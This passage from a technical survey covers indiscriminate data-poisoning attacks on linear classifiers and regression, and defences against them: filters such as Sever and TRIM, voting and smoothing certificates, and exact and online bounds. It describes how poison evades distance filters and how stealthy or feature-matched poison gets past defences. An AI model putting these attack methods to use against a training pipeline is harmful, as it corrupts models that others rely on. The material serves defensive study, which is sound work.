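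Doubling θ_c doubles Sep, SD and Size without changing any predictions, so Suya and colleagues compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Datasets with higher ratios should be more resistant to poisoning.

As a simple example, suppose two datasets have features that vary independently with a variance of 1 and must lie between −5 and 5. One has a single feature that averages 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class. The other has 100 features that each average 0.2 in the positive class and −0.2 in the negative class. By symmetry, the best model gives every feature the same weight, c.

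| | One strong feature | 100 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Sep | 4c | 40c |
| SD | c | 10c |
| Size | 10c | 1,000c |
| Sep/SD | 4 | 4 |
| Sep/Size | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Both datasets have a clean error of about 2.3%, but the attacker has ten times as much room in the second, relative to the gap between the classes. High dimension is therefore harmful when the model spreads its weight over many weak features. Features with zero weight add nothing to Size, no matter how many there are.

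The upper bound is loose. At 3% poison with no regularization, it is about 0.79 for the first dataset and 7 for the second, which is too large to be useful.

The ratios also measure the effect of a filter. In the earlier example with 10,000 features of variance 1, centroids 4 apart and a radius of 100, the sphere filter alone gives a Sep/Size of about 0.02. Adding a slab with a half-width of 1.5 raises it to 0.57 if the model's weight vector points along the line between the centroids, but only to about 0.09 if the vector is 10 degrees off that line.

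### The survey of undefended datasets

Suya and colleagues ran the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, plus their own greedy attack from 2020, with 3% poison and no filter. The table gives the most damaging result for a linear SVM. MNIST-6-9 and MNIST-4-9 are other pairs of handwritten digits, and Adult is a dataset for predicting personal income.

| Dataset | Clean error | Added error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
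|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST-6-9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST-4-9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The damage varied more than tenfold between datasets, but the four attacks usually did similar damage to the same dataset. This suggests the differences come mainly from the data, although all four attacks could share a weakness. The pattern was much the same for logistic regression.

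Clean error is a poor guide to how much damage poisoning can do. To make Filtered Enron, the researchers removed the 3% of points nearest the clean model's boundary. Clean error fell to almost zero, yet the attacks did slightly more damage than before the filtering. Adult has by far the highest clean error and is among the hardest datasets to damage further.

Suya and colleagues computed the ratios in the table only on test points that the clean model classifies correctly, because the attacker can add errors only there. Adult fits the theory less well when all test points are included. Its Sep/SD drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. Its Sep/Size drops only to 0.18, still higher than for any of the vulnerable datasets, so Sep/Size seems more reliable than Sep/SD when clean error is high.

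Suya and colleagues' error figure for Dogfish combines training and test data, because the attacker had seen the test set and fitted the poison to it. On the test set alone, the error rose from 0.8% to 31.8%, while the training error reached only 6.5%. At 0.1% poison, or about two points, the test error was already 9.5%. An attacker without the test set would probably do much less damage, but on Dogfish, training loss is clearly a poor substitute for test loss.

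The researchers ran two further tests on MNIST-1-7. In the first, they let poisoned pixels range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The clean data and the clean model stayed the same, but Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02 and the added error rose from 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points. In the second, they replaced points far from the boundary with copies of points near it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the added error rose to 8.1 percentage points, but Sep/Size also fell by about half, so this test does not isolate the effect of separation.

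### Shrinking the feasible set and improving the features

A defender can try to raise either ratio. To raise Sep/Size, Suya and colleagues added the sphere and slab filters together.

| Dataset and poison | Added error, no filter → filters | Clean error, no filter → filters | Sep/Size, no filter → filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, 10% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 1.2% → 2.4% | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Dogfish, 3% | 8.7 → 4.3 | 0.8% → 1.2% | 0.05 → 0.12 |
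| Enron, 3% | 31.9 → 25.6 | 2.9% → 3.2% | 0.01 → 0.11 |

The filters left Sep/SD unchanged, so they seem to work by shrinking the feasible set along the model's direction. With filters, Enron and Dogfish have almost the same Sep/Size, but poisoning still adds six times as much error on Enron. Enron's classes are as poorly separated as they were without filters, and no reasonable filter threshold will change that.

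In the 2023 study by Suya and colleagues, filters lowered the final error on Enron by only 6 points, from 34.8% to 28.8%, with the rest of the setup unchanged. Koh and colleagues reached 23.7% in 2018, but the 11-point gap between that figure and the undefended 34.8% does not measure the filters' effect, because the two studies generated their decoys differently and the 2018 poison had to get past five filters, each tested alone. The IMDB results have a similar problem. The attacks were too slow for Suya and colleagues to run on that dataset, so they used the added error from the defended tests of 2018, which probably understates the damage to an undefended model.

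Better features can improve separation. Suya and colleagues took photographs of trucks and ships from the CIFAR-10 image dataset and trained linear models on features from several neural networks. Deeper networks with more training gave higher ratios and less added error, with a correlation of −0.98 between the added error and each ratio. The networks' pretraining data had included trucks and ships. When the researchers left both classes out, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size, though longer training still helped. The comparison covers only a handful of networks, but it suggests that a defender with very low ratios could try better features as well as a stricter filter.

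### Which bad models are within reach

The three quantities describe a whole dataset, but a defender may also want to know whether an attacker with a given poison fraction could produce a particular bad model. Lu and colleagues call a model reachable if some poison makes the total training gradient zero at that model.

Lu and colleagues' threshold, ε ≥ ⟨θ, g⟩/m, appeared earlier as a minimum every attack must meet. If the attacker can use any input, meeting it is also enough for an attack on a two-class linear model to succeed, except when ⟨θ, g⟩ is zero. If ⟨θ, g⟩ is negative, any amount of poison is enough. They tested this with logistic regression on 200 points clustered around four corners of a square, using targets that misclassify every point. Their attack cut accuracy from 100% to 0%, but only after the poison fraction passed the threshold.

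Least-squares regression has no such threshold. Unlike in classification, the attacker can give a poisoned point an arbitrarily large label, so the point's influence is unlimited and even a tiny fraction of poisoned data can produce any target model.

However, an attacker can do great damage without reaching the target. For logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, Lu and colleagues chose a target that lowers accuracy by 71 points. Their formula for ten classes puts the poison fraction needed to reach it at just under 30%. Their attack lowered accuracy by 64 points with 10% poison and by 23 points with 3%. Keeping the poisoned pixels within the range of the clean data roughly halved the damage at 3%, which again suggests that the size of the feasible set matters.

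### Linear layers on pretrained features

Many current linear classifiers are trained on features from a large, frozen pretrained network. The reachability results apply directly to these classifiers because the frozen network replaces each input with a fixed list of features. However, an attacker who can only upload images has to find images that produce the harmful features.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. They trained linear layers on CIFAR-10 using two frozen networks, one pretrained on the CIFAR-10 images without labels and the other on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The attacker added 1,500 poisoned images, equal to 3% of the training set. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

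| Attack | Network pretrained on CIFAR-10 (clean accuracy 89.7%) | Network pretrained on ImageNet (clean accuracy 93.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sets the features directly | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Attacker uses images with no limits | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Attacker keeps images valid and close to real ones | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Feature matching | 6.3 | 21.5 |

The unlimited images look like noise and have pixel values 100 to 290 times larger than normal, so a simple range check would catch them. Feature matching, a subtler method, first finds harmful features and then adjusts real images until the network's output comes close to them. On the ImageNet network, about 12% of the resulting images (181) still had abnormally large pixel values, and removing them cut the loss from 21.5 to 7.2 points.

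Lu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to turn harmful features back into images. Tests that set features directly, as those on Dogfish did, may therefore greatly overstate what someone could do by uploading photographs. This gap could narrow, because Lu and colleagues do not know why the conversion is so hard.

High clean accuracy did not protect these models either. The ImageNet network was more accurate but easier to poison, perhaps because its pretraining images differ from CIFAR-10. It also produces four times as many features, so the cause is unclear from this comparison. A vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, reached 98.9% clean accuracy but still lost 6.3 points to feature matching after the removal of abnormal images.

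### What the theory cannot yet predict

A defender can use the ratios to rank datasets, but not to predict how many percentage points of error to expect. Suya and colleagues tried to narrow the range by minimizing the upper bound over all models instead of using the clean model. With 3% poison and no filter, they got approximate error limits of 20.1% on MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% on Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%, respectively. Based on those limits alone, even MNIST-1-7 would look vulnerable.

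The evidence for the ranking is also thin, because three of the seven datasets in the table are pairs of MNIST digits and two are versions of Enron. The ranking can fail when the models differ, too. A ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 had better ratios than a small network on MNIST, but published attacks raised its error by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the MNIST network.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture, by Wang, Levine and Feizi, states that a training set of N points can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned points, where n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs to classify a given test point. The conjecture covers any learner and any dataset, but n is usually unknown. Suya and colleagues also argue that it is too pessimistic for indiscriminate attacks, because it lets the attacker choose separate poison for every test point, while an indiscriminate attack must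 use the same poisoned points against all of them.

It may be impossible to compute a dataset's exact robustness to poisoning efficiently in general. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2025 that the problem is NP-complete for targeted attacks that only change labels, even with linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. They compute lower and upper bounds on robustness instead. Their proof does not cover indiscriminate attacks that add points.

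## Stronger filters and other kinds of guarantee

On the Enron spam dataset, poison equal to 3% of the clean data got past the sphere and slab filters and raised the error to 23.7%. Both filters test each point's position separately, so they cannot detect a group of points that look normal individually but all shift the model in the same direction. A filter called Sever looks for that shared effect. Other methods calculate how many training points an attacker would have to change to alter a prediction, without trying to identify the poison.

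### How Sever finds a coordinated group

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) relies on the observation that poison can do much damage only if its gradients are large and point in a consistent direction. Jacob Steinhardt, the first author of the 2017 bound, also worked on *Sever*. The method repeats five steps.

1. Train the model on all the remaining points.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the trained model. For the hinge loss, this is −yx if the point has positive loss and zero if the model fits it fully.
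3. Subtract the average gradient from each one, and find the direction v along which the results vary most.
4. Score each point by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. Delete the points with the highest scores.

The version with a proof stops once the total score is low enough that clean points alone could account for it. Until then, it draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score and deletes every point that scores above it. When most of the total score comes from poisoned points, this deletes more poisoned points than clean ones on average. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that runs for a fixed number of rounds and deletes a fixed share of the points in each. For classification, they filtered each class separately, which worked better.

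In the earlier example, a class has 10,000 clean points with 10,000 features of variance 1, and the attacker adds 300 points at distance 100, all in one direction. The sphere filter cannot separate the poisoned points from the clean ones, which are also about 100 from the centroid. If every point has positive hinge loss, the gradients vary exactly as the points do, and the direction of greatest variance is almost exactly the attacker's direction. Each poisoned point then scores about 9,400, while a typical clean point scores less than 10.

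The low-rank filter finds much the same direction as Sever but keeps the points that lie along it. Concentrated poison therefore gets past that filter but is easier for Sever to detect.

### How much damage can escape Sever

The balance of gradients at the trained model shows how much the attacker can still do. If we leave out the penalty, the gradients of all the points add up to zero there, so if the average clean gradient is g, the average poison gradient must be −g/ε. If g has length 0.3 and ε is 0.03, the average poison gradient has length 10.

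The poison therefore adds at least ε × (‖g‖/ε)² = ‖g‖²/ε per clean point to the sum of squared gradients along that direction, or 3 in this example. If the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, the poison stands out unless ‖g‖ is roughly σ√ε or less. With σ = 1 and 3% poison, that limit is about 0.17.

A small g matters because g is zero at the best model for the clean data. For a convex loss, the extra clean loss is at most ‖g‖ times the distance between the trained model and the best one. Sever's main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 9/10, the method finds a model whose true average gradient is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus any error left over from training. This bound does not include the number of features. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that simple outlier removal tolerates only a poison fraction of about 1/√d, where d is the number of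 features, or 1.4% for Enron's 5,116. Sever also allows a stronger attacker than the 2017 game does, one that can replace clean points as well as add new ones.

The theory does not cover Enron, however, because the dataset is too small. For the hinge loss, the guarantee requires on the order of d/ε points, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 3% poison, that is about 170,000 emails, and Enron has 4,137. Even with enough data, the bound on the extra loss is of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.4 before constants.

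The theorem also assumes that clean gradients vary little in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that this held for their datasets but say that real data often have a few directions of large natural variation. In such data, Sever could delete a legitimate group of points and miss poison in another direction. Unlike a distance filter, however, Sever does not penalize an unusual group of clean points for being far from the centroid if the model fits them with zero loss, because their gradients are then zero.

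### Sever against the Enron attacks

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron using Koh and colleagues' attack method with 96 settings. They compared Sever with filters that score points by distance from the mean, loss or gradient length, and with a method that fits models to random subsets. At 1% poison, Sever's highest error over all the attacks was 7.3%, while the highest errors for the alternatives ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

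At 3% poison, two rounds of Sever were not always enough. The error never exceeded 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks, but on the other six it was much higher, up to 13.5%. In those six, the model initially classified some poisoned points correctly with zero loss, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. After Sever deleted the rest of the poison, the model changed and badly misclassified these points, which then did further damage. A third round of deletion reduced the error to 7.4% or less on all six attacks.

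That is still more than twice the clean error of 3%, but far below the 23.7% that Koh and colleagues reached against other filters. The test favoured Sever because the researchers added the third round after looking at the attacks that had succeeded, and because they set the share of points to delete using the true poison fraction, which a real defender would have to guess. For Enron at 3% poison, their formula deletes about 10% of each class in total, to allow for an attacker who puts all the poison in the smaller class.

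More importantly, the attack method predates Sever. Choosing the worst of 96 settings makes the test harder, but none of those attacks limits its gradients along a shared direction or deliberately hides poison in layers. A defender who plans to rely on Sever should retest it with such constraints added to the attacks.

### Loss trimming and stealthy attacks on regression

Sever was later tested in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The standard defence there is TRIM, which trains on a random subset, keeps the points with the smallest errors under that model, trains on those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. It deletes as many points as the defender expects to be poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* shows that TRIM depends heavily on this guess, because a low guess leaves poison in the data and a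 high one removes useful clean points. The paper's own version, iTrim, searches for a suitable number of points to delete.

In the same paper, adding just 2% poison to a dataset for dosing the blood thinner warfarin cut the share of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by a median of 21% over seven kinds of model. Huber regression, which limits the influence of points with large errors, was barely affected. But this attack pushes labels to extreme values, which produces the kind of large error that Huber regression and TRIM handle well.

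Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied an attacker who avoids large errors. The attacker maximizes

α × (test error) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection),

where the risk is lowest for points about one typical error away from the clean regression line. Plenty of clean points lie there too. Each poisoned point does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. The researchers argue that this is realistic for networks of similar sensors, where a single flaw can expose many devices.

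In tests of TRIM, Huber regression and Sever on four datasets, most of the defences made predictions worse than no defence did when α was 0.1, meaning the attacker cared mostly about stealth. Even when the attacker cared only about damage, some defences helped only while poison made up less than about 15% of the training data. With enough poison, the fitted line moves so far that the clean points have larger errors than the poisoned ones, so a defence that deletes points with large errors deletes clean data.

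These results show that Sever can fail even when an attack isn't aimed at it, because the attacker in these tests did not know which defence was in use. They do not overturn the Enron result, since they concern regression and often involve much more poison.

As a remedy, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian regression, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and rejects points too far outside the resulting band. Poison that conflicts with the clean data widens the band, so the filter rejects points less readily as the poison increases. BayesClean does not need trusted data or an estimate of the poison fraction, and it beat most alternatives once poison exceeded 20–30%. However, the attacks were not designed to evade it, so the result deserves the same caution as Sever's. Any defence is worth comparing with an undefended model on trusted test data.

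### From average loss to single predictions

None of these filters gives a usable numerical guarantee for a dataset like Enron. The 2017 bound does give a number, but it limits only the average loss. If a bound guarantees an error rate below 5%, an attacker may still be able to choose which inputs the model gets wrong.

A pointwise certificate guarantees that the prediction for one particular input stays the same if the attacker changes at most r training points, where r is the certified radius. This protects against targeted attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that certificates based on voting also cover backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

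Pointwise certificates also bound the damage from indiscriminate attacks. If 80% of test inputs have a correct prediction and a certified radius of at least 50, no attack that changes 50 training points can raise the test error above 20%. This bound can be loose because it assumes the attacker could change a different set of 50 points for each test input, while a real attack has to use one set for all of them.

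### Voting over disjoint parts of the data

The simplest way to get such a certificate is to let each training point influence only one vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and predicts by majority vote. Each point's part depends only on a hash, a number computed from the point's contents, so an attacker who adds points cannot move the others to different parts.

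Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and for some input 700 classifiers vote "legitimate" and 300 vote "spam". An attacker who controls one part can flip one vote, which reduces the gap of 400 by 2. After 199 changed parts, the vote is at worst 501 to 499, so the prediction stays the same. With 200, the attacker can force a tie, which changes the prediction unless ties go to the original winner. Adding or deleting a point affects one part, but replacing a point can affect two, because the new version may belong to a different part.

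The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the data. If changing any 199 points in the received data would not alter the outcome of the vote, and the attacker changed at most 199, training on the original data would have given the same prediction. The certificate does not guarantee that this prediction is correct.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images (about 0.8% of the training set), but only nine (about 0.02%) on CIFAR-10, which is harder. For attackers who change only labels, they divide the data into parts without using the labels, so changing an image's label doesn't move it to another part. Each classifier can also use features learned from all the unlabelled images. This raised the CIFAR-10 figure to more than 300 changed labels.

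Voting can withstand a lot of poison only if the parts are small. To withstand εn added points, the winner must lead by more than 2εn votes, so there must be more than 2εn parts. At ε = 3%, this leaves at most about 17 training points per part, and with parts that large, every classifier has to agree. A classifier might learn to distinguish 1s and 7s using 17 images, but it would learn little about spam from 17 emails and 5,100 word features. So voting will probably do best on the easy datasets where the sphere and slab filters already work. On Enron, it is more promising against an attacker who adds a handful of emails than against one who adds 124.

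Some of this limit may be unavoidable. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each classifier learns from as few examples as possible. Defences can still improve within that factor. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses smaller partitions and trains several classifiers on each, so that their training sets overlap. The analyst can then work out which votes each partition could change instead of assuming the worst for every partition.

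A defender can combine voting with a filter and keep the certificate by splitting the dataset before filtering it. Each part then has its own sphere and slab filters, so a poisoned point still affects only one vote. If the defender filters the whole dataset first, one poisoned point can shift a centroid and change which points survive in many parts, and the certificate no longer holds.

### Smoothing over random labels

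Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee against label changes. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' 2020 version, the defender makes many copies of the training set, changes each label at random with probability q, and trains a linear classifier on each copy. The final prediction is the classifiers' most common answer. Because the labels are already noisy, changing one has little effect on the result. With two classes, each changed label can reduce the winner's share of the votes by at most 1 − 2q. If q is 0.49, this is 2 percentage points, so changing 19 labels cannot overturn an answer with 90% of the votes. More precise calculations certify predictions against more changes. More noise makes each label matter less, but also makes the classifiers less accurate and large majorities rarer. On CIFAR-10, this method certified half of the test images against 175 changed labels, compared with the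 more than 300 that Levine and Feizi reached by voting.

Randomness is also necessary in theory. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows the test example and can alter a share η of the training data. If a fair coin is tossed n times, for example, the number of heads is usually within about √n of n/2, so an attacker who knows the next result can change roughly √n past results and make a majority rule predict the wrong side. A learner that chooses its answer at random, giving better-fitting answers higher probability, is harder to manipulate because small changes in the data only slightly change those probabilities.

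Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable extra error is about √(Dη), up to logarithmic factors, where D is the VC dimension. For a linear classifier with an offset, D is the number of features plus one. With 10 features and η = 0.1%, the bound is about 10 percentage points. With Enron's 5,116 features, it is above 100%, so no learner can offer a useful guarantee for every distribution. Useful certificates have to rely on properties of the particular dataset, such as a wide margin in the vote.

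### Exact certificates for support vector machines

Voting and smoothing treat each classifier as a black box, and voting makes the worst-case assumption that a single change is enough to flip a classifier's vote. An exact certificate instead gives the true number of changes a model can withstand. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam et al., 2024) does this for SVMs whose training labels an attacker can change.

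The method begins with the nested problem in which the attacker chooses the labels and the defender then trains the SVM. In the SVM's dual form, the model is a weighted sum of the training points. A set of equations and either-or conditions identifies the optimal weights and replaces the inner training problem. Each label and each either-or condition becomes a variable that is 0 or 1. The remaining products of variables can be rewritten as linear constraints, which leaves a mixed-integer linear program that gives an exact answer because no step involves an approximation.

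This problem depends on the inputs only through the inner products between pairs of points, so the same method works for kernel models, which replace the inner product with another measure of similarity to learn curved boundaries. With a suitable kernel, it also covers very wide neural networks.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that the method takes too much computing time to be practical for more than a few hundred training points. They found conditions under which the calculation takes polynomial time, which lets them certify wide networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

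They also use exact certificates to improve voting. Suppose there are ten parts, the vote is 7 to 3, and ties go to the winner. The attacker has to turn three votes. Under a black-box certificate, one changed label might be enough to turn each vote, so the prediction is guaranteed to survive only two changes. If the analyst can show that every winning classifier withstands 29 changed labels, the attacker needs at least 90, and the prediction survives 89. In general, the analyst has to find the set of votes that would change the prediction with the fewest label changes, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues show is also possible in polynomial time. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this extra information certified up to 26.5% more label changes for the median test image than 1,000 parts without it. Larger parts can thus give better classifiers and, at least against label changes, stronger certificates.

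Attackers who can change the inputs too are harder to certify against. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* expresses the entire training run, with every gradient step and the final test, as one optimization problem. The attacker may alter or replace a limited number of training points. The objective can be the number of test errors, so the solution gives the exact worst case, which the 2017 bound only approximates. However, the 2017 bound covers an attacker who adds points instead of replacing them. The certificate holds for one set of starting weights and one order of the data. So far, the method has produced exact results only for small linear models, so its main use is to check how loose the faster bounds are.

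### How many labels decide a prediction

A related question is how many training labels an attacker must change to get a chosen answer for one input. Gupta and colleagues define this number as the fewest changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the attacker's answer. They prove that deciding whether the number is below a given value is NP-complete, using the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link (minimum vertex cover).

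Each node becomes a training point with label −1, and each link becomes a point with label +1 that combines the features of its two nodes with one extra feature. The target input has only the extra feature. To label the target −1 and still fit the links, a classifier needs a positive label on at least one node of every link. The minimum number of label changes is therefore the size of the smallest set of nodes that touches every link.

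For a lower bound, Gupta and colleagues split the training data into small groups, solve a mixed-integer program exactly for each, and add up the results. Any changes that work for the whole dataset must also work within each group, so the total cannot exceed the true value. For an upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count the original training points it gets wrong.

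The two bounds are often far apart. For a census dataset with 80,136 training points, the upper bound averaged 2,542 changes and the lower bound averaged 87. The lower bound was zero for about 85% of the test inputs. On average, the upper bound took less than two minutes per input to compute, and the lower bound took less than four.

Gupta and colleagues' definition also means that the lower bound is not a certificate for a model that misclassifies some training points, as most do. Suppose 101 training points are at the same place, 51 positive and 50 negative, and the target is right next to them. An SVM labels the target positive, and changing one label is enough to reverse that. But no classifier fits both labels at the same place, so under the definition the attacker has to make all 101 labels agree, which takes at least 50 changes.

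### Attackers who adapt during training

All the certificates so far assume that the attacker chooses the poison before training begins. When a system updates its model with each new piece of feedback, the attacker can watch the model and choose the next point accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) bounds the long-run average loss that such an attacker can cause. The bound assumes that each new point is poisoned with probability ε, and that the attacker knows the current model and can choose any point in a fixed feasible set.

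Let L(θ) be the loss the attacker wants to raise, and θ′ the model after the next update. For any function V that assigns a number to each model, the long-run average loss is at most

max over θ and feasible poison of [L(θ) + (expected value of V(θ′)) − V(θ)].

This works because the rises and falls of V cancel out over a long run, so adding the average change in V does not alter the average loss. As with U(θ) in the 2017 method, any choice of V gives a valid bound, and the analyst looks for one that makes the bound low.

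For example, suppose a learner estimates a mean by moving its estimate θ a fraction η of the way towards each new point. Clean points average 0, 3% of points are poisoned, and poisoned points cannot exceed 10. The attacker wants to maximize θ, so L(θ) = θ. With V(θ) = θ/η, the expected change in V is 0.03z − θ, where z is the poisoned point. Adding the loss θ leaves 0.03z, which is at most 0.3. An attacker who always sends 10 achieves a long-run average loss of exactly 0.3, so the bound is tight and the attacker gains nothing by adapting to the learner.

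For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, Bose and colleagues restricted V to quadratic functions and relaxed the problem into a convex one. They tested the certificates on pairs of image classes with 1–5% poison, and on a model that predicts how helpful people will find a language model's answers. On the images, the loss under three simple attacks always stayed below the certificate.

The calculation requires the clean distribution, which a defender usually doesn't know in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore use similar datasets, such as other pairs of digits, to choose a learning rate and regularization strength that keep both the ordinary loss and the certificate low. Their feasible set for classification is a ball around the origin, so a defender who uses sphere and slab filters would have to adapt the calculation to benefit from them.

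### An upper bound for poisoned regression

The idea behind the 2017 bound, making the defender move first, also works in regression. Sato and colleagues use it for the learned indexes described earlier, where the attacker inserts keys to make a regression line less accurate. They fix the slope before the attacker chooses the poison but let the defender adjust the offset afterwards. For a positive slope, the worst attack then puts all the poison either on one existing key or on the smallest and largest keys. This leaves few cases to check, and the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of keys.

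The bound relies on restrictions specific to this problem, including a single input feature and poison that must lie between the smallest and largest legitimate keys. It also allows duplicate keys, which the real index does not. Most of the bound's looseness comes from reversing the order of moves when the keys are sparse, and from allowing duplicates when they are very dense. The attack's practical effect is modest, with lookups taking up to 1.6 times as long at 20% poison.

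### Choosing a method

When an attacker can supply a few percent of a dataset like Enron, Sever has the best test results among these methods but no useful certificate. It makes sense to run the sphere filter first, to remove extreme points with little computation, and then at least three rounds of Sever. Voting is better when particular predictions matter and the attacker can supply only a few points in a large dataset. If outsiders can change labels but not inputs, the defender can certify against many more changes.

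| Method | What it bounds | Attacker | Main assumptions | Cost | Needs clean data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 certified bound | Training loss, and approximately the average test loss | Adds points that pass a fixed filter | Convex loss, and a filter that keeps the clean points | One convex optimization | Yes |
| Sever | Extra average loss, up to unknown constants | Replaces or adds a share of the points | Clean gradients vary little in every direction, with many more points than features | A few rounds of training | No, but the simple version needs the poison fraction |
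| Voting over disjoint parts | Changes to one prediction | Adds or deletes a limited number of points | Parts large enough to learn from | One small model per part | No |
| Smoothing over labels | Changes to one prediction | Changes a limited number of labels | Linear classifier that works with noisy labels | Many models, or an equivalent calculation | No |
| Exact label certificate | Changes to one prediction, exactly | Changes a limited number of labels | SVM or kernel model | A few hundred training points at most, except in special cases | No |
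| Exact certificate for a training run | Test errors or another chosen measure, exactly | Alters or replaces a limited number of points | Fixed starting weights and data order | Feasible only for small linear models | Yes, to bound test errors |
| Bounds on targeted label changes | Number of changes needed for one prediction | Changes labels without knowing the training method | A linear classifier that fits every changed label | A few minutes per prediction | No |
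| Certificate for online learning | Long-run average loss | Watches the model and adapts each point | Fixed chance of poison and bounded inputs | Convex optimization | Yes, or similar datasets |
| Bound for learned indexes | Squared error on all keys | Inserts keys within the existing range | Linear regression on one feature | Almost proportional to the number of keys | Yes |
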